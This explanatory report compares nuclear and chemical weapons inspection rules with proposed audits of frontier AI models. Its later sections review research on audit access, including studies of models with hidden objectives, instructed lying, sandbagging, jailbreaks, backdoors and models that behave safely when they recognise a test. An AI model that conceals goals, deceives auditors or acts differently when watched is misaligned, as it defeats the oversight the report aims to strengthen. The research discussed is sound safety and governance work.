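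A state's right to object to individual inspectors would hinder AI inspections more than nuclear ones. The IAEA can replace one nuclear engineer with another, but few people outside the leading developers know how to test a frontier model, and a state could reject most of them for having once worked for a competitor. External auditors would probably face the same objection, since they also need visas and building access.

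IAEA inspectors normally give between 24 hours' and a week's notice of a routine visit, although they may make some visits unannounced. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors already visiting a site can request access to any place on it with two hours' notice. The state's representatives may accompany them if this does not delay the inspectors. Inspectors may not operate the plant or direct its staff. They must ask the operator to carry out any procedure they want to see, so an AI inspector bound by the same rule could not enter prompts directly.

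### Managed access and the duty of silence

Managed access is an inspection rule that lets the inspected party shield sensitive items while giving inspectors enough access to reach a conclusion. Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can request managed access to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The operator of an enrichment plant might cover a control panel and lead inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors could still wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, because the arrangements must let them do what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

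Article 7 names no one to settle disputes over how much a state may shield from inspectors. A state that shields too much still risks an adverse finding, because under the 1972 model agreement the Board can act when the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone missing, even without proof that anyone took it. An AI auditor would need the same option of reporting that its access was too poor to support a conclusion, and permission to publish that finding.

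If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, the model agreement also lets inspectors read it on the state's premises. The state does not have to send it to Vienna as long as it stays available for further examination. This is the nearest nuclear equivalent to letting an auditor examine model weights at the developer's site without taking a copy.

The IAEA may not pass on what it learns through an agreement to "any State, organization or person", except for what the Board and the staff who work on safeguards (the agency's term for these checks) need to know. It may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The protocol also requires the agency to have rules on handling secrets, staff contracts and breaches, which the Board must approve and periodically review. MIRI's draft treaty on AI uses very similar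 wording to protect secrets.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that such agreements have to balance transparency against privacy. The IAEA gives its inspectors broad access but lets them share what they learn with almost nobody. Its model agreement restricts disclosure to any organisation or person, so an AI agreement that copied the clause would exclude external auditors unless the drafters added an exception.

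### The IAEA's external auditor

The IAEA's *Appointment of the External Auditor* (2021) sets out the terms for the agency's External Auditor. The General Conference, in which all member states sit, appoints the head of a member state's national audit office for a single six-year term, and only the conference can remove the auditor early. Eight national offices competed for the 2022 to 2027 term, including those of Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom, and India's won, as NDTV reported.

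The External Auditor examines the accounts, which includes checking that the financial statements match the books, that spending followed the rules and that the money in the bank exists. The auditor may also comment on financial controls and the financial consequences of administrative practices, and must report fraud or waste. Before including a criticism in the report, the auditor must give the Director General a chance to explain.

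It is less clear whether the auditor can see safeguards files. The auditor has free access to all records the auditor considers necessary for the audit. The auditor can obtain confidential records by applying to the Director General, but must avoid quoting from them directly. The terms do not mention safeguards files. However, the audit covers the accounts, and the 1972 model agreement allows only the Board and staff with a need to know to receive the information inspectors obtain. Together, these rules would probably let the auditor see an inspector's travel claim but not the inspector's measurements.

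According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025), the auditor gave an unqualified opinion, meaning that the accounts were sound. The agency spent €164.4 million of its regular operating budget on nuclear verification that year. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the money was spent as the accounts state, but the opinion does not cover whether the inspectors drew the right conclusions.

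The appointment rules are still worth copying. All members elect the External Auditor for one term, and management cannot dismiss the auditor. The AI designs lack this kind of auditor. The auditor's work could also be widened, because the General Conference and the Board may ask for "certain specific examinations" and separate reports. A majority could conceivably request a review of how inspectors handle evidence. A state that opposed the review would have a good case under the confidentiality clause.

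### Chemical inspections and the observer

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is in some ways a closer match for AI because OPCW inspectors regularly visit privately owned chemical plants. Under the convention's confidentiality annex, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could harm that state or the convention's implementation. The secretariat may release confidential information only through set procedures and for the convention's purposes, though a state can consent to the release of its own. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A commission of people nominated by member states can settle disputes over breaches, and the Director-General can waive the immunity of an official who commits a serious one.

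The convention also lists what a host may do under managed access during a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances, and admit inspectors to a random selection of rooms rather than all of them. It may also log off its computers. This is reasonable in a chemical plant, where the evidence is physical, but in an AI laboratory it would shut inspectors out of the systems they had come to examine.

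A state that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer, who can be a national of that state or of another member state. The observer can talk to the requesting state's embassy throughout and make recommendations, which the inspectors follow as far as they see fit. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of what they find. The host decides how much of the site the observer may enter. It can refuse the observer altogether, but the final report then records the refusal.

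Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer, the only outsider in either the nuclear or the chemical system who watches inspectors at work. The observer represents the accuser, however, and so is hardly an independent auditor. An AI treaty could give the role to a neutral third party and keep the rule that any refusal to admit the observer is recorded, which takes little effort and makes a refusal embarrassing. It is hard to judge how well this would work, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

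### One sample, from collection to report

The OPCW's designated laboratories are the closest case of third parties handling an inspectorate's evidence. These national laboratories analyse samples that the OPCW cannot, or should not, analyse alone. In March 2018 Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what had poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter and a police officer in Salisbury. Although Britain had requested technical help rather than an inspection of a suspect, the samples went to designated laboratories as usual.

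An OPCW team collected environmental samples in Salisbury and blood from the three patients, and recorded everyone who handled the samples. (In an ordinary inspection, the plant's own staff usually draw the sample while inspectors watch, and the host may keep a portion for its own tests.) Chemists at the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands divided the samples, replaced the labels with codes and added control samples whose contents only they knew. The coded vials then went to designated laboratories. The convention requires at least two for any off-site analysis, so that a mistake or dishonesty at one would show up when the results were compared.

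The laboratories reported to the OPCW secretariat, which compared their findings with each other and with the controls. On 12 April the OPCW published a summary that confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity. The OPCW named the substance only in a confidential report for member states, and did not say in either version who was responsible.

Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found BZ, a different agent. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in one of its own control samples and had nothing to do with Salisbury. The control had worked as intended in the laboratory, but it led to a public dispute. An auditor with the list of codes could probably have checked the OPCW's explanation in an afternoon, which would have made it harder for Russia to dispute.

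Laboratories earn their designation through proficiency tests. The OPCW sends them samples with unknown contents, and they have about two weeks to identify the relevant chemicals and document how they did it. A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not there fails the test. To qualify, a laboratory needs good marks in three tests in a row, and it has to keep passing to stay on the list. Many of these laboratories belong to governments, some to defence ministries, so their independence depends mainly on the coding of samples and the use of more than one laboratory.

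An AI body could test evaluators in the same way by giving them several models, one of which has a dangerous skill that the organisers have planted and hidden. Blind coding would be harder than with vials, because a model's answers may name its developer when a tester asks, and an experienced tester may recognise the model's style.

Designated laboratories also have no say in which samples inspectors take or how the secretariat interprets the results. After a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the OPCW concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Leaked documents then showed that some of its inspectors had disagreed with the analysis. Independent investigators appointed by the OPCW to examine the leak found in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Another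 OPCW team later re-examined the attack and attributed it to the Syrian air force. No rule provided for an outside auditor with access to the working papers, who might have settled earlier whether the OPCW had treated the dissent fairly.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Arms controllers have worked for decades on a harder version of this problem. To confirm that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, an inspector has to measure their radiation, which also reveals their design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed detector and computer that takes the measurement, compares it with a rule and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

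In the template method, the two sides first agree on a reference warhead. The inspector might pick one at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. A machine records the warhead's radiation pattern and stores it under both sides' seals. When another object arrives in a closed container, the machine measures it, compares the two patterns internally and lights a lamp to show whether they match.

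Both sides then have to trust the electronics. The host worries about a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries about a hidden switch that turns the light green. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

A zero-knowledge check removes much of the need for trust, because the sensitive pattern never enters a computer. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method in *Nature* in 2014. The machine fires neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors that simply count arrivals. Let t be the number of neutrons that would reach a given detector through the reference warhead, and N a total that both sides know. The host secretly loads each detector in advance with N − t counts. If s neutrons arrive through the object under test, the detector ends at N − t + s, which equals N everywhere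 if the two objects match. In this invented example, N is 1,000:

| Detector | Reference warhead, t | Loaded in advance, N − t | Total with a genuine warhead | Neutrons through a fake, s | Total with the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 600 | 900 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, every detector reads 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted, so the reading reveals nothing about the design. The preloaded counts fluctuate randomly in the same way as real counts, so the noise reveals nothing either. A fake produces a different count at detector B. A genuine warhead that is slightly misaligned would also change the counts, which could reveal part of the design, so the host has a strong reason to align the objects carefully.

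A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides by coin toss which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. If the host has tailored one set to the fake, the inspector has an even chance of putting it behind the wrong object. A cheating host goes undetected through n rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds.

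Some of these methods have worked in tests. American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, and Britain and Norway later built one together. In 2016 Princeton researchers tested the neutron method on patterns of metal cubes, and in 2018 a group at MIT tested a related technique on stand-ins for warheads. But no treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge check to confirm that a warhead is genuine. The Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such equipment from 1996, ended in 2002 without an agreement to use it. New START, the 2010 American–Russian treaty, used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were not nuclear.

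Cryptographic proofs about AI models apply the idea behind warhead inspection to software. In warhead inspection, a match establishes only that two objects are the same, which is enough because everyone already knows that a warhead is dangerous. An AI auditor who learned that a model on sale matches the one in the laboratory would still need to know whether the laboratory's tests were any good.

### Krawec's comparison of tools

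*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's tools individually, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" treat the agency as a whole. Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She considers how complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several countries, who would want it and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether an IAEA for AI is a good idea.

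She rates the Open Source Information System as the most feasible of the three tools she discusses at length. This internal IAEA database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

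Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than they must, such as details of their trade in uranium ore concentrates. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. They could add incident reports or the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. However, companies choose what to report. Krawec gives inventory listings a low rating. A nuclear plant must itemise all its nuclear material, and a data centre could similarly list its chips and other hardware, but this would require an authority with the power to demand the list. She would have companies submit these lists in confidence, as states do with the IAEA.

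Krawec's ratings are one researcher's judgements of how easily somebody could start using each tool, not how much it would reveal. The easiest tool uses only public information. With it, an outside auditor could notice that an AI body had missed a data centre listed in planning records, but could not tell whether the body had misread a test. The auditor would learn more from the inventory, but that is the tool Krawec would keep confidential.

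Her more general lesson is that checks should overlap. The IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors measure and what it finds in open sources, so a false statement has to be consistent with both to go undetected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, three relying on chips or devices attached to them and three on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin soon, but states could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers solve many problems.

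### Copies, updates and private owners

Nuclear inspection depends on bookkeeping. The IAEA compares the amount of material in a plant's records with the amount IAEA inspectors measure, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for." If the records show 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 97, they ask whether measurement error can explain the gap. The agency's technical conclusion states the amount unaccounted for and its limits of accuracy.

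Nothing comparable is possible with model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, with nothing missing from the inventory. This also undermines part of the designated-laboratory system as a precedent for AI. OPCW laboratories return unused portions of a sample and so no longer have them, but an evaluator could return a drive of weights and keep a copy. It is therefore safer to bring the evaluator to the model.

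Chips are a better target because they are physical and expensive, and comparatively few factories make the advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. They think most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research, but expect that physical inspection can often substitute for them. However, inspectors who count chips can estimate only roughly how much a country could train, and they learn little about what it has trained.

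*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb, but judging what an AI model can do requires an inspector about as capable as the developer. This argument is strongest for hidden abilities, which a weak tester will miss. It is weaker for audits of inspectors, because a competent outsider who couldn't run the test better can still see that the inspectors tested the wrong version or ignored a bad result.

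AI models also change much faster than reactors. The 1972 model agreement sets the maximum for routine visits by allowing one-sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days, per reactor. That suits a machine that changes little over a year. A developer may alter a model or its filters every week, and could replace the model before the three months for objecting to an inspector had run out. A snapshot of a model is easier to identify than a chemical sample, because its short digital fingerprint changes if a single weight does. But it is hard to show that the snapshot the auditor saw is the model people are using, and to keep showing it after each update.

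The last difference is ownership. The IAEA's agreements are with states, and it has no power to force entry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that any AI equivalent would have the same limit. Where companies own the sites, national law has to apply the treaty's access rules to them. The U.S. Code requires a separate notice each time the IAEA seeks access under the protocol, and inspectors must show their credentials to the owner or operator before they enter. Chemical companies have received comparable visits since the 1990s, so private ownership alone does not rule out inspection. A government can still refuse foreign testers, as the American restrictions on Britain's AISI showed.

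The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires each state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the system's findings against its own measurements. Few governments have a similar system for AI, and the developers' records are often the only ones. An international AI body would have to rely on those records or compile its own, and its auditor would have little else to compare them with.

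## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

Before 2024, most outside audits of leading AI models relied on black-box access, and some companies preferred this. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and argued that auditors need more than black-box access.

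An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. They may therefore miss a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that only a particular input triggers. When the system refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the model or a separate filter. A developer who knows the test questions could also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

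Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to run any computation on a model without being able to copy its weights. They also want auditors to see the documentation, code and internal test results. But their paper reviews earlier research and does not measure how much each kind of access improves an audit. Researchers have since begun to measure this, mostly by giving a model a known flaw and checking who can find it.

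### Knowledge that prompts fail to bring back

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether an auditor who can alter a model finds dangers that prompting alone would miss. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, "unlearn" biology that could help someone cause harm. This produced 64 models, and they added one from another group. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that work only through the model's input and six that tamper with its weights or activations.

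The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing would give about 25%. The most successful unlearning method cut the score to 26%. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, while tampering raised it to 66%. An auditor limited to inputs would probably have reported that the knowledge was gone.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, was especially effective. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Britain's AISI also supplied an input attack that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

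Input tests can therefore prove that a model is dangerous but cannot show how dangerous it could become. Tampering gives a more cautious estimate. That estimate may be too cautious for a model that users can reach only through a company's website and cannot retrain, but it is realistic for a model whose weights are public or might be stolen. All the models in the experiment are versions of one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

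### Trading access against data and computing power

Auditors need data and compute as well as access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together to see whether more of one could make up for less of another. The paper, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, appeared in late November and is the most systematic measurement so far.

The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and returns a verdict. They first gave the probe the audited model's final output, then added its raw scores, and then added the activations of its hidden layers (the network's intermediate stages) one layer at a time, working back from the output towards the input. They measured data as the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had, and compute as the number of parameters in the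 probe.

The researchers trained 64 probes for each combination of the three resources, with different random choices each time, and scored them on unseen cases. They then drew contour lines joining the combinations that performed equally well. If a line connects a combination with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, an auditor who is refused more of one can ask for more of the other.

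They did this for three tasks. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference in a model's average prediction between two groups of people. The second was to spot manipulated answers, where a developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. The third was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

For the fairness task, the score is the average error of the estimate. For the other two, it is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

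| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
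| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer |
| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUROC rises by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest probes | With 3,000 transcripts, AUROC averaged over the four models rises by 0.035 at most; the effect can be larger with fewer transcripts |

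Access mattered little for the fairness gap because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. If A marks the group a person belongs to and f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, the gap is

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

where E means the average. Suppose a model approves 60% of loan applicants in one group and 45% in the other, a gap of 0.15. An auditor who simply compares two applicants from each group would typically be off by about 0.5, which is useless. With 50 from each group the typical error falls to about 0.1. Looking inside the model does not add applicants to the sample, so the auditor would do better to ask for more queries.

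Manipulated answers are a different problem because the outputs are false. When an auditor asks about one applicant, the developer could run the model on a similar applicant whom the model rejects, then report that rejection. A bare "no" is plausible for either applicant, so the auditor would almost need a copy of the model to know the answer was wrong. Probes that used only the yes-or-no answers detected manipulation no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries.

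The raw score added 0.08 to the average AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably still carries details of the applicant the model actually processed, which later layers have discarded. The average of 0.69 is still far from reliable, though it includes auditors with only one query.

The test was also fairly easy for the auditor, because the simulated developer handed over genuine activations, but for the wrong input. A developer willing to fake an answer might fake the activations too. This would be harder to do consistently across several layers, but Goyal and colleagues did not test it. An auditor who receives a model's answers through an international inspectorate would have to consider whether either the developer or the inspectorate had replaced them.

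In the lie detection experiment, models judged whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is a city, and some had been instructed to deceive the user. The probes saw the question and the reply but not those instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, they reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. On average, more data did not fully make up for less access, though it could for one of the four models, Mistral.

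The decisive layer here is the first one the auditor reaches when working back from the output, about 97% of the way through the network. By that point the model has processed the instruction to lie, and its activations may still carry a trace of that instruction that does not appear in the reply. Each layer in these models also adds to a running record that passes to the next, so examining earlier layers may add little new information. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

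The probes did worse on lies that arose in other ways, as would be expected if they were partly detecting the instruction. With all the data and access available, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds. Probes for Llama and Mistral performed at about chance on one new kind, in which a model picked a wrong answer to a hazardous question after the user had mentioned a harmful purpose. Training on more transcripts of the familiar kind generally made the probes that used hidden layers worse at detecting the new kinds of lie. An auditor should therefore be wary of a lie detector that has performed well only in a developer's demonstration.

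The small classifiers had five inputs each and learned from artificial data. The language models were much closer to real products, but they were open-weight, so the researchers could inspect their internals completely, and the transcripts came labelled as honest or dishonest. A real auditor rarely has such labels. The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because another method might do better than these probes.

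Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. This seems right, and it would let companies and auditors trade one for another. A company that refuses to show its activations might agree to ten times as many queries, which would be worth accepting for a fairness audit but not for one meant to catch manipulated answers. But the experiment did not cover fine-tuning, training data or internal documents, and real auditors may get less access than it tested. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, could not query the main model involved.

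### Finding a hidden objective

An auditing game that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues described in 2025 did include access to training data. Four teams searched a language model for an objective that its makers had hidden in it, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues attribute the three teams' success to their access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which had access only through an ordinary programming interface, failed.

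The game is good evidence that deeper access can help, but it involved only four teams and one model. The successful side also had access to both the training data and the weights. If the clue lay mainly in the data, an auditor could have found it without access to the weights. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, treats the study of training data as a separate method from black-box questioning and white-box analysis. The distinction matters in a negotiation because a developer may let an auditor examine its data but not its weights, or the reverse. Black-box access was also not enough in a separate game about sandbagging.

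A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), makes the advantage of white-box access look less certain. The researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each attempt, it questioned a model, used one additional tool or set of tools, and finished with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool or set of tools.

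With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many different texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped on some of the easier models, where five of them raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

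These results count against the idea that more access always produces a better audit, but they depend on the auditor's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, lost among irrelevant findings or failed to interpret. A human specialist or a stronger agent might have done more with the same activations. The agent also had no access to training data, unlike the successful auditors in the auditing game. The best black-box tools lost most of their advantage on the hardest models, which had been trained on example conversations and trained more strongly not to confess.

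In this experiment, "black-box" access also included more than a chat window. The agent could write the opening words of the model's reply, or have the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. Many public products don't allow this. If an agreement promised "black-box access" and the auditor received only a customer account, the auditor could lack the tools that worked best.

### Three levels of access

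*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this kind of ambiguity by proposing three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. The levels are meant to match what the EU's Code of Practice might count as appropriate access. They apply to tests for dangerous capabilities, whereas the AI Assurance Levels described earlier, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade audits of a whole company.

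| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier versions, a version that does not refuse, written reasoning, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | The system prompt, a list of safeguards, topics in the training data, and the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 working days | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
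| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and output probabilities | A detailed description of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do, and how well its safeguards survive targeted attacks |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Probably the most accurate estimate, and whether the company's reported results hold up |

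AL1 provides more access than it may seem to, because it includes a version of the model that has no training to refuse. If the public version refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, the evaluator learns only that the safeguards worked on that occasion. With the version that has no training to refuse, the evaluator can find out whether the model knew the answer. But if that version also gives a poor answer, the evaluator at AL1 still can't rule out that a little fine-tuning would produce a better one, as it did with the unlearned biology. At AL2, the evaluator could fine-tune the model to check.

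Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could offer AL2 now. They consider the added security risk manageable, although fine-tuning results and details of weak filters could help an attacker if they leaked. They expect AL3 to suit models much more capable than their predecessors, or cases where a model's release depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. The conclusions in the table are informed judgements, because the researchers did not run the same evaluation at all three levels and compare the findings. In AuditBench, the agent gained less from white-box tools than from good prompting, which is a reason for some caution about AL3 in particular.

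Charnock and colleagues also differ somewhat from Goyal and colleagues on whether one resource can replace another. Charnock's group says that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, since output probabilities give steadier results from fewer samples. But they doubt that the different aspects of access are true substitutes. For example, an evaluator with a complete description of the training data may still miss a backdoor that would be easier to find in the activations. Both positions seem defensible, because whether one resource can replace another depends on what the auditor is looking for. A single access level written into a treaty would therefore give too much access for some questions and too little for others.

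### What 300 clean runs can support

Even with good access, an auditor who finds nothing wrong has to decide how much to claim. If a model behaves safely in response to 300 different requests to carry out a risky task, its true failure rate may still be above zero.

Let p be the true probability of failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

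(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For 300 clean runs, 3/n is 1%, so the auditor can report with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. A model that fails on average once in every 200 runs would still have about a 22% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. The auditor would need about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim of "below 0.1%" and about 30,000 for "below 0.01%". A model that receives a million such requests could fail almost 10,000 times and still have a failure rate below 1%.

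The runs also have to be independent and typical of how people will use the model. If the auditor wrote ten requests and rephrased each one 30 times, the 300 runs might provide little more evidence than ten, which would support only an upper bound of about 26%. The bound describes an average over requests like those in the sample. An attacker would look for the one phrasing that works, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case.

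A model that recognises tests breaks a more basic assumption, that it behaves the same way during the audit as afterwards. Suppose the model fails at a rate p in ordinary use but behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share r of the auditor's runs. The auditor will then see failures at a rate of only p(1 − r). After 300 clean runs, the auditor can conclude that p(1 − r) is below 1%, but if the model recognises 90% of the tests, p could be as high as 10%. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean runs can put a limit on p.

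The auditor rarely knows r. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joe Needham and others whose title says that language models "often know when they are being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, the testing organisation Apollo Research raised this concern in an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. The model showed low rates of deception, which could mean that it was honest or that it had noticed the test.

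More black-box queries of the same kind cannot settle which of these is true. An auditor with logs of real use could draw test requests from them, which should make the tests harder to recognise, and could check whether the model behaves worse outside tests. Full transcripts of a company's own tests might include model-generated comments that a scenario looks artificial. Activations might show that the model treats tests differently even when its output does not mention them, although a probe trained to detect this could fail on unfamiliar cases, as the lie detectors did. An auditor without logs, transcripts or activations should claim only that the failure rate was below 1% under test conditions.

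## What could leak, from model weights to dangerous findings

An auditor could lose or steal the same logs, transcripts and activations that make an audit more reliable. The most serious secrets are model weights and dual-use findings, and they differ greatly in size. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes. If the building's only outside connection carried 10 megabytes a second, copying the model out would take more than two days, and somebody might notice the transfer. A trick for getting past a model's refusals may fit in one sentence, which an auditor can memorize.

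### Why nobody can undo the theft of weights

A company that finds intruders using its model can shut them out. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report of unauthorised access to Mythos, a model it had released only to selected firms because of its hacking ability. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the intruders came in through a supplier's systems and that Anthropic had found no breach of its own systems. One of the intruders worked for a contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the group guessed the model's online location partly from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, which the group knew from a data breach at another supplier. The model apparently stayed on machines where Anthropic could monitor its use and cut off access.

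If someone steals the weights, the company loses that control. It cannot see the thief's prompts, and its later safety fixes never reach the stolen copy. The damage may fade as better models appear, but copies will still exist.

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classifies the leak as accidental exposure, because Meta did not intend it and had protected the files poorly.

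An international body that held several developers' models would be a more valuable target than any single developer. Suppose five developers each face a 2% chance a year of having their weights stolen, and each gives a copy to a body that faces the same 2%. If the risks are independent, each model's chance of theft rises to about 4%, because thieves could steal it from either place. There is also a 2% chance that a single break-in at the body exposes all five models. Without the body, the chance of all five being stolen in one year would be about one in 300 million. These figures are invented, and they probably understate the body's risk, since thieves would put more effort into stealing five models than one.

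The body's staff would also come from many countries, some with competing AI industries. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Leaked weights could help a rival state catch up or give criminals a model to misuse. An international body might be able to afford better security than a small developer, but this would not protect the developer's own copy. Sending inspectors to the developers would avoid creating a second copy. A joint laboratory would have to hold its own weights, but could keep them in one place.

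### The taskforce's map of the risks

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, produced the most detailed study of how outside access could go wrong. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and its report draws on discussions with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier AI laboratories.

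Hurel and colleagues divide the risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.
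- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone tricks an unaltered model into ignoring its safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out through a mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
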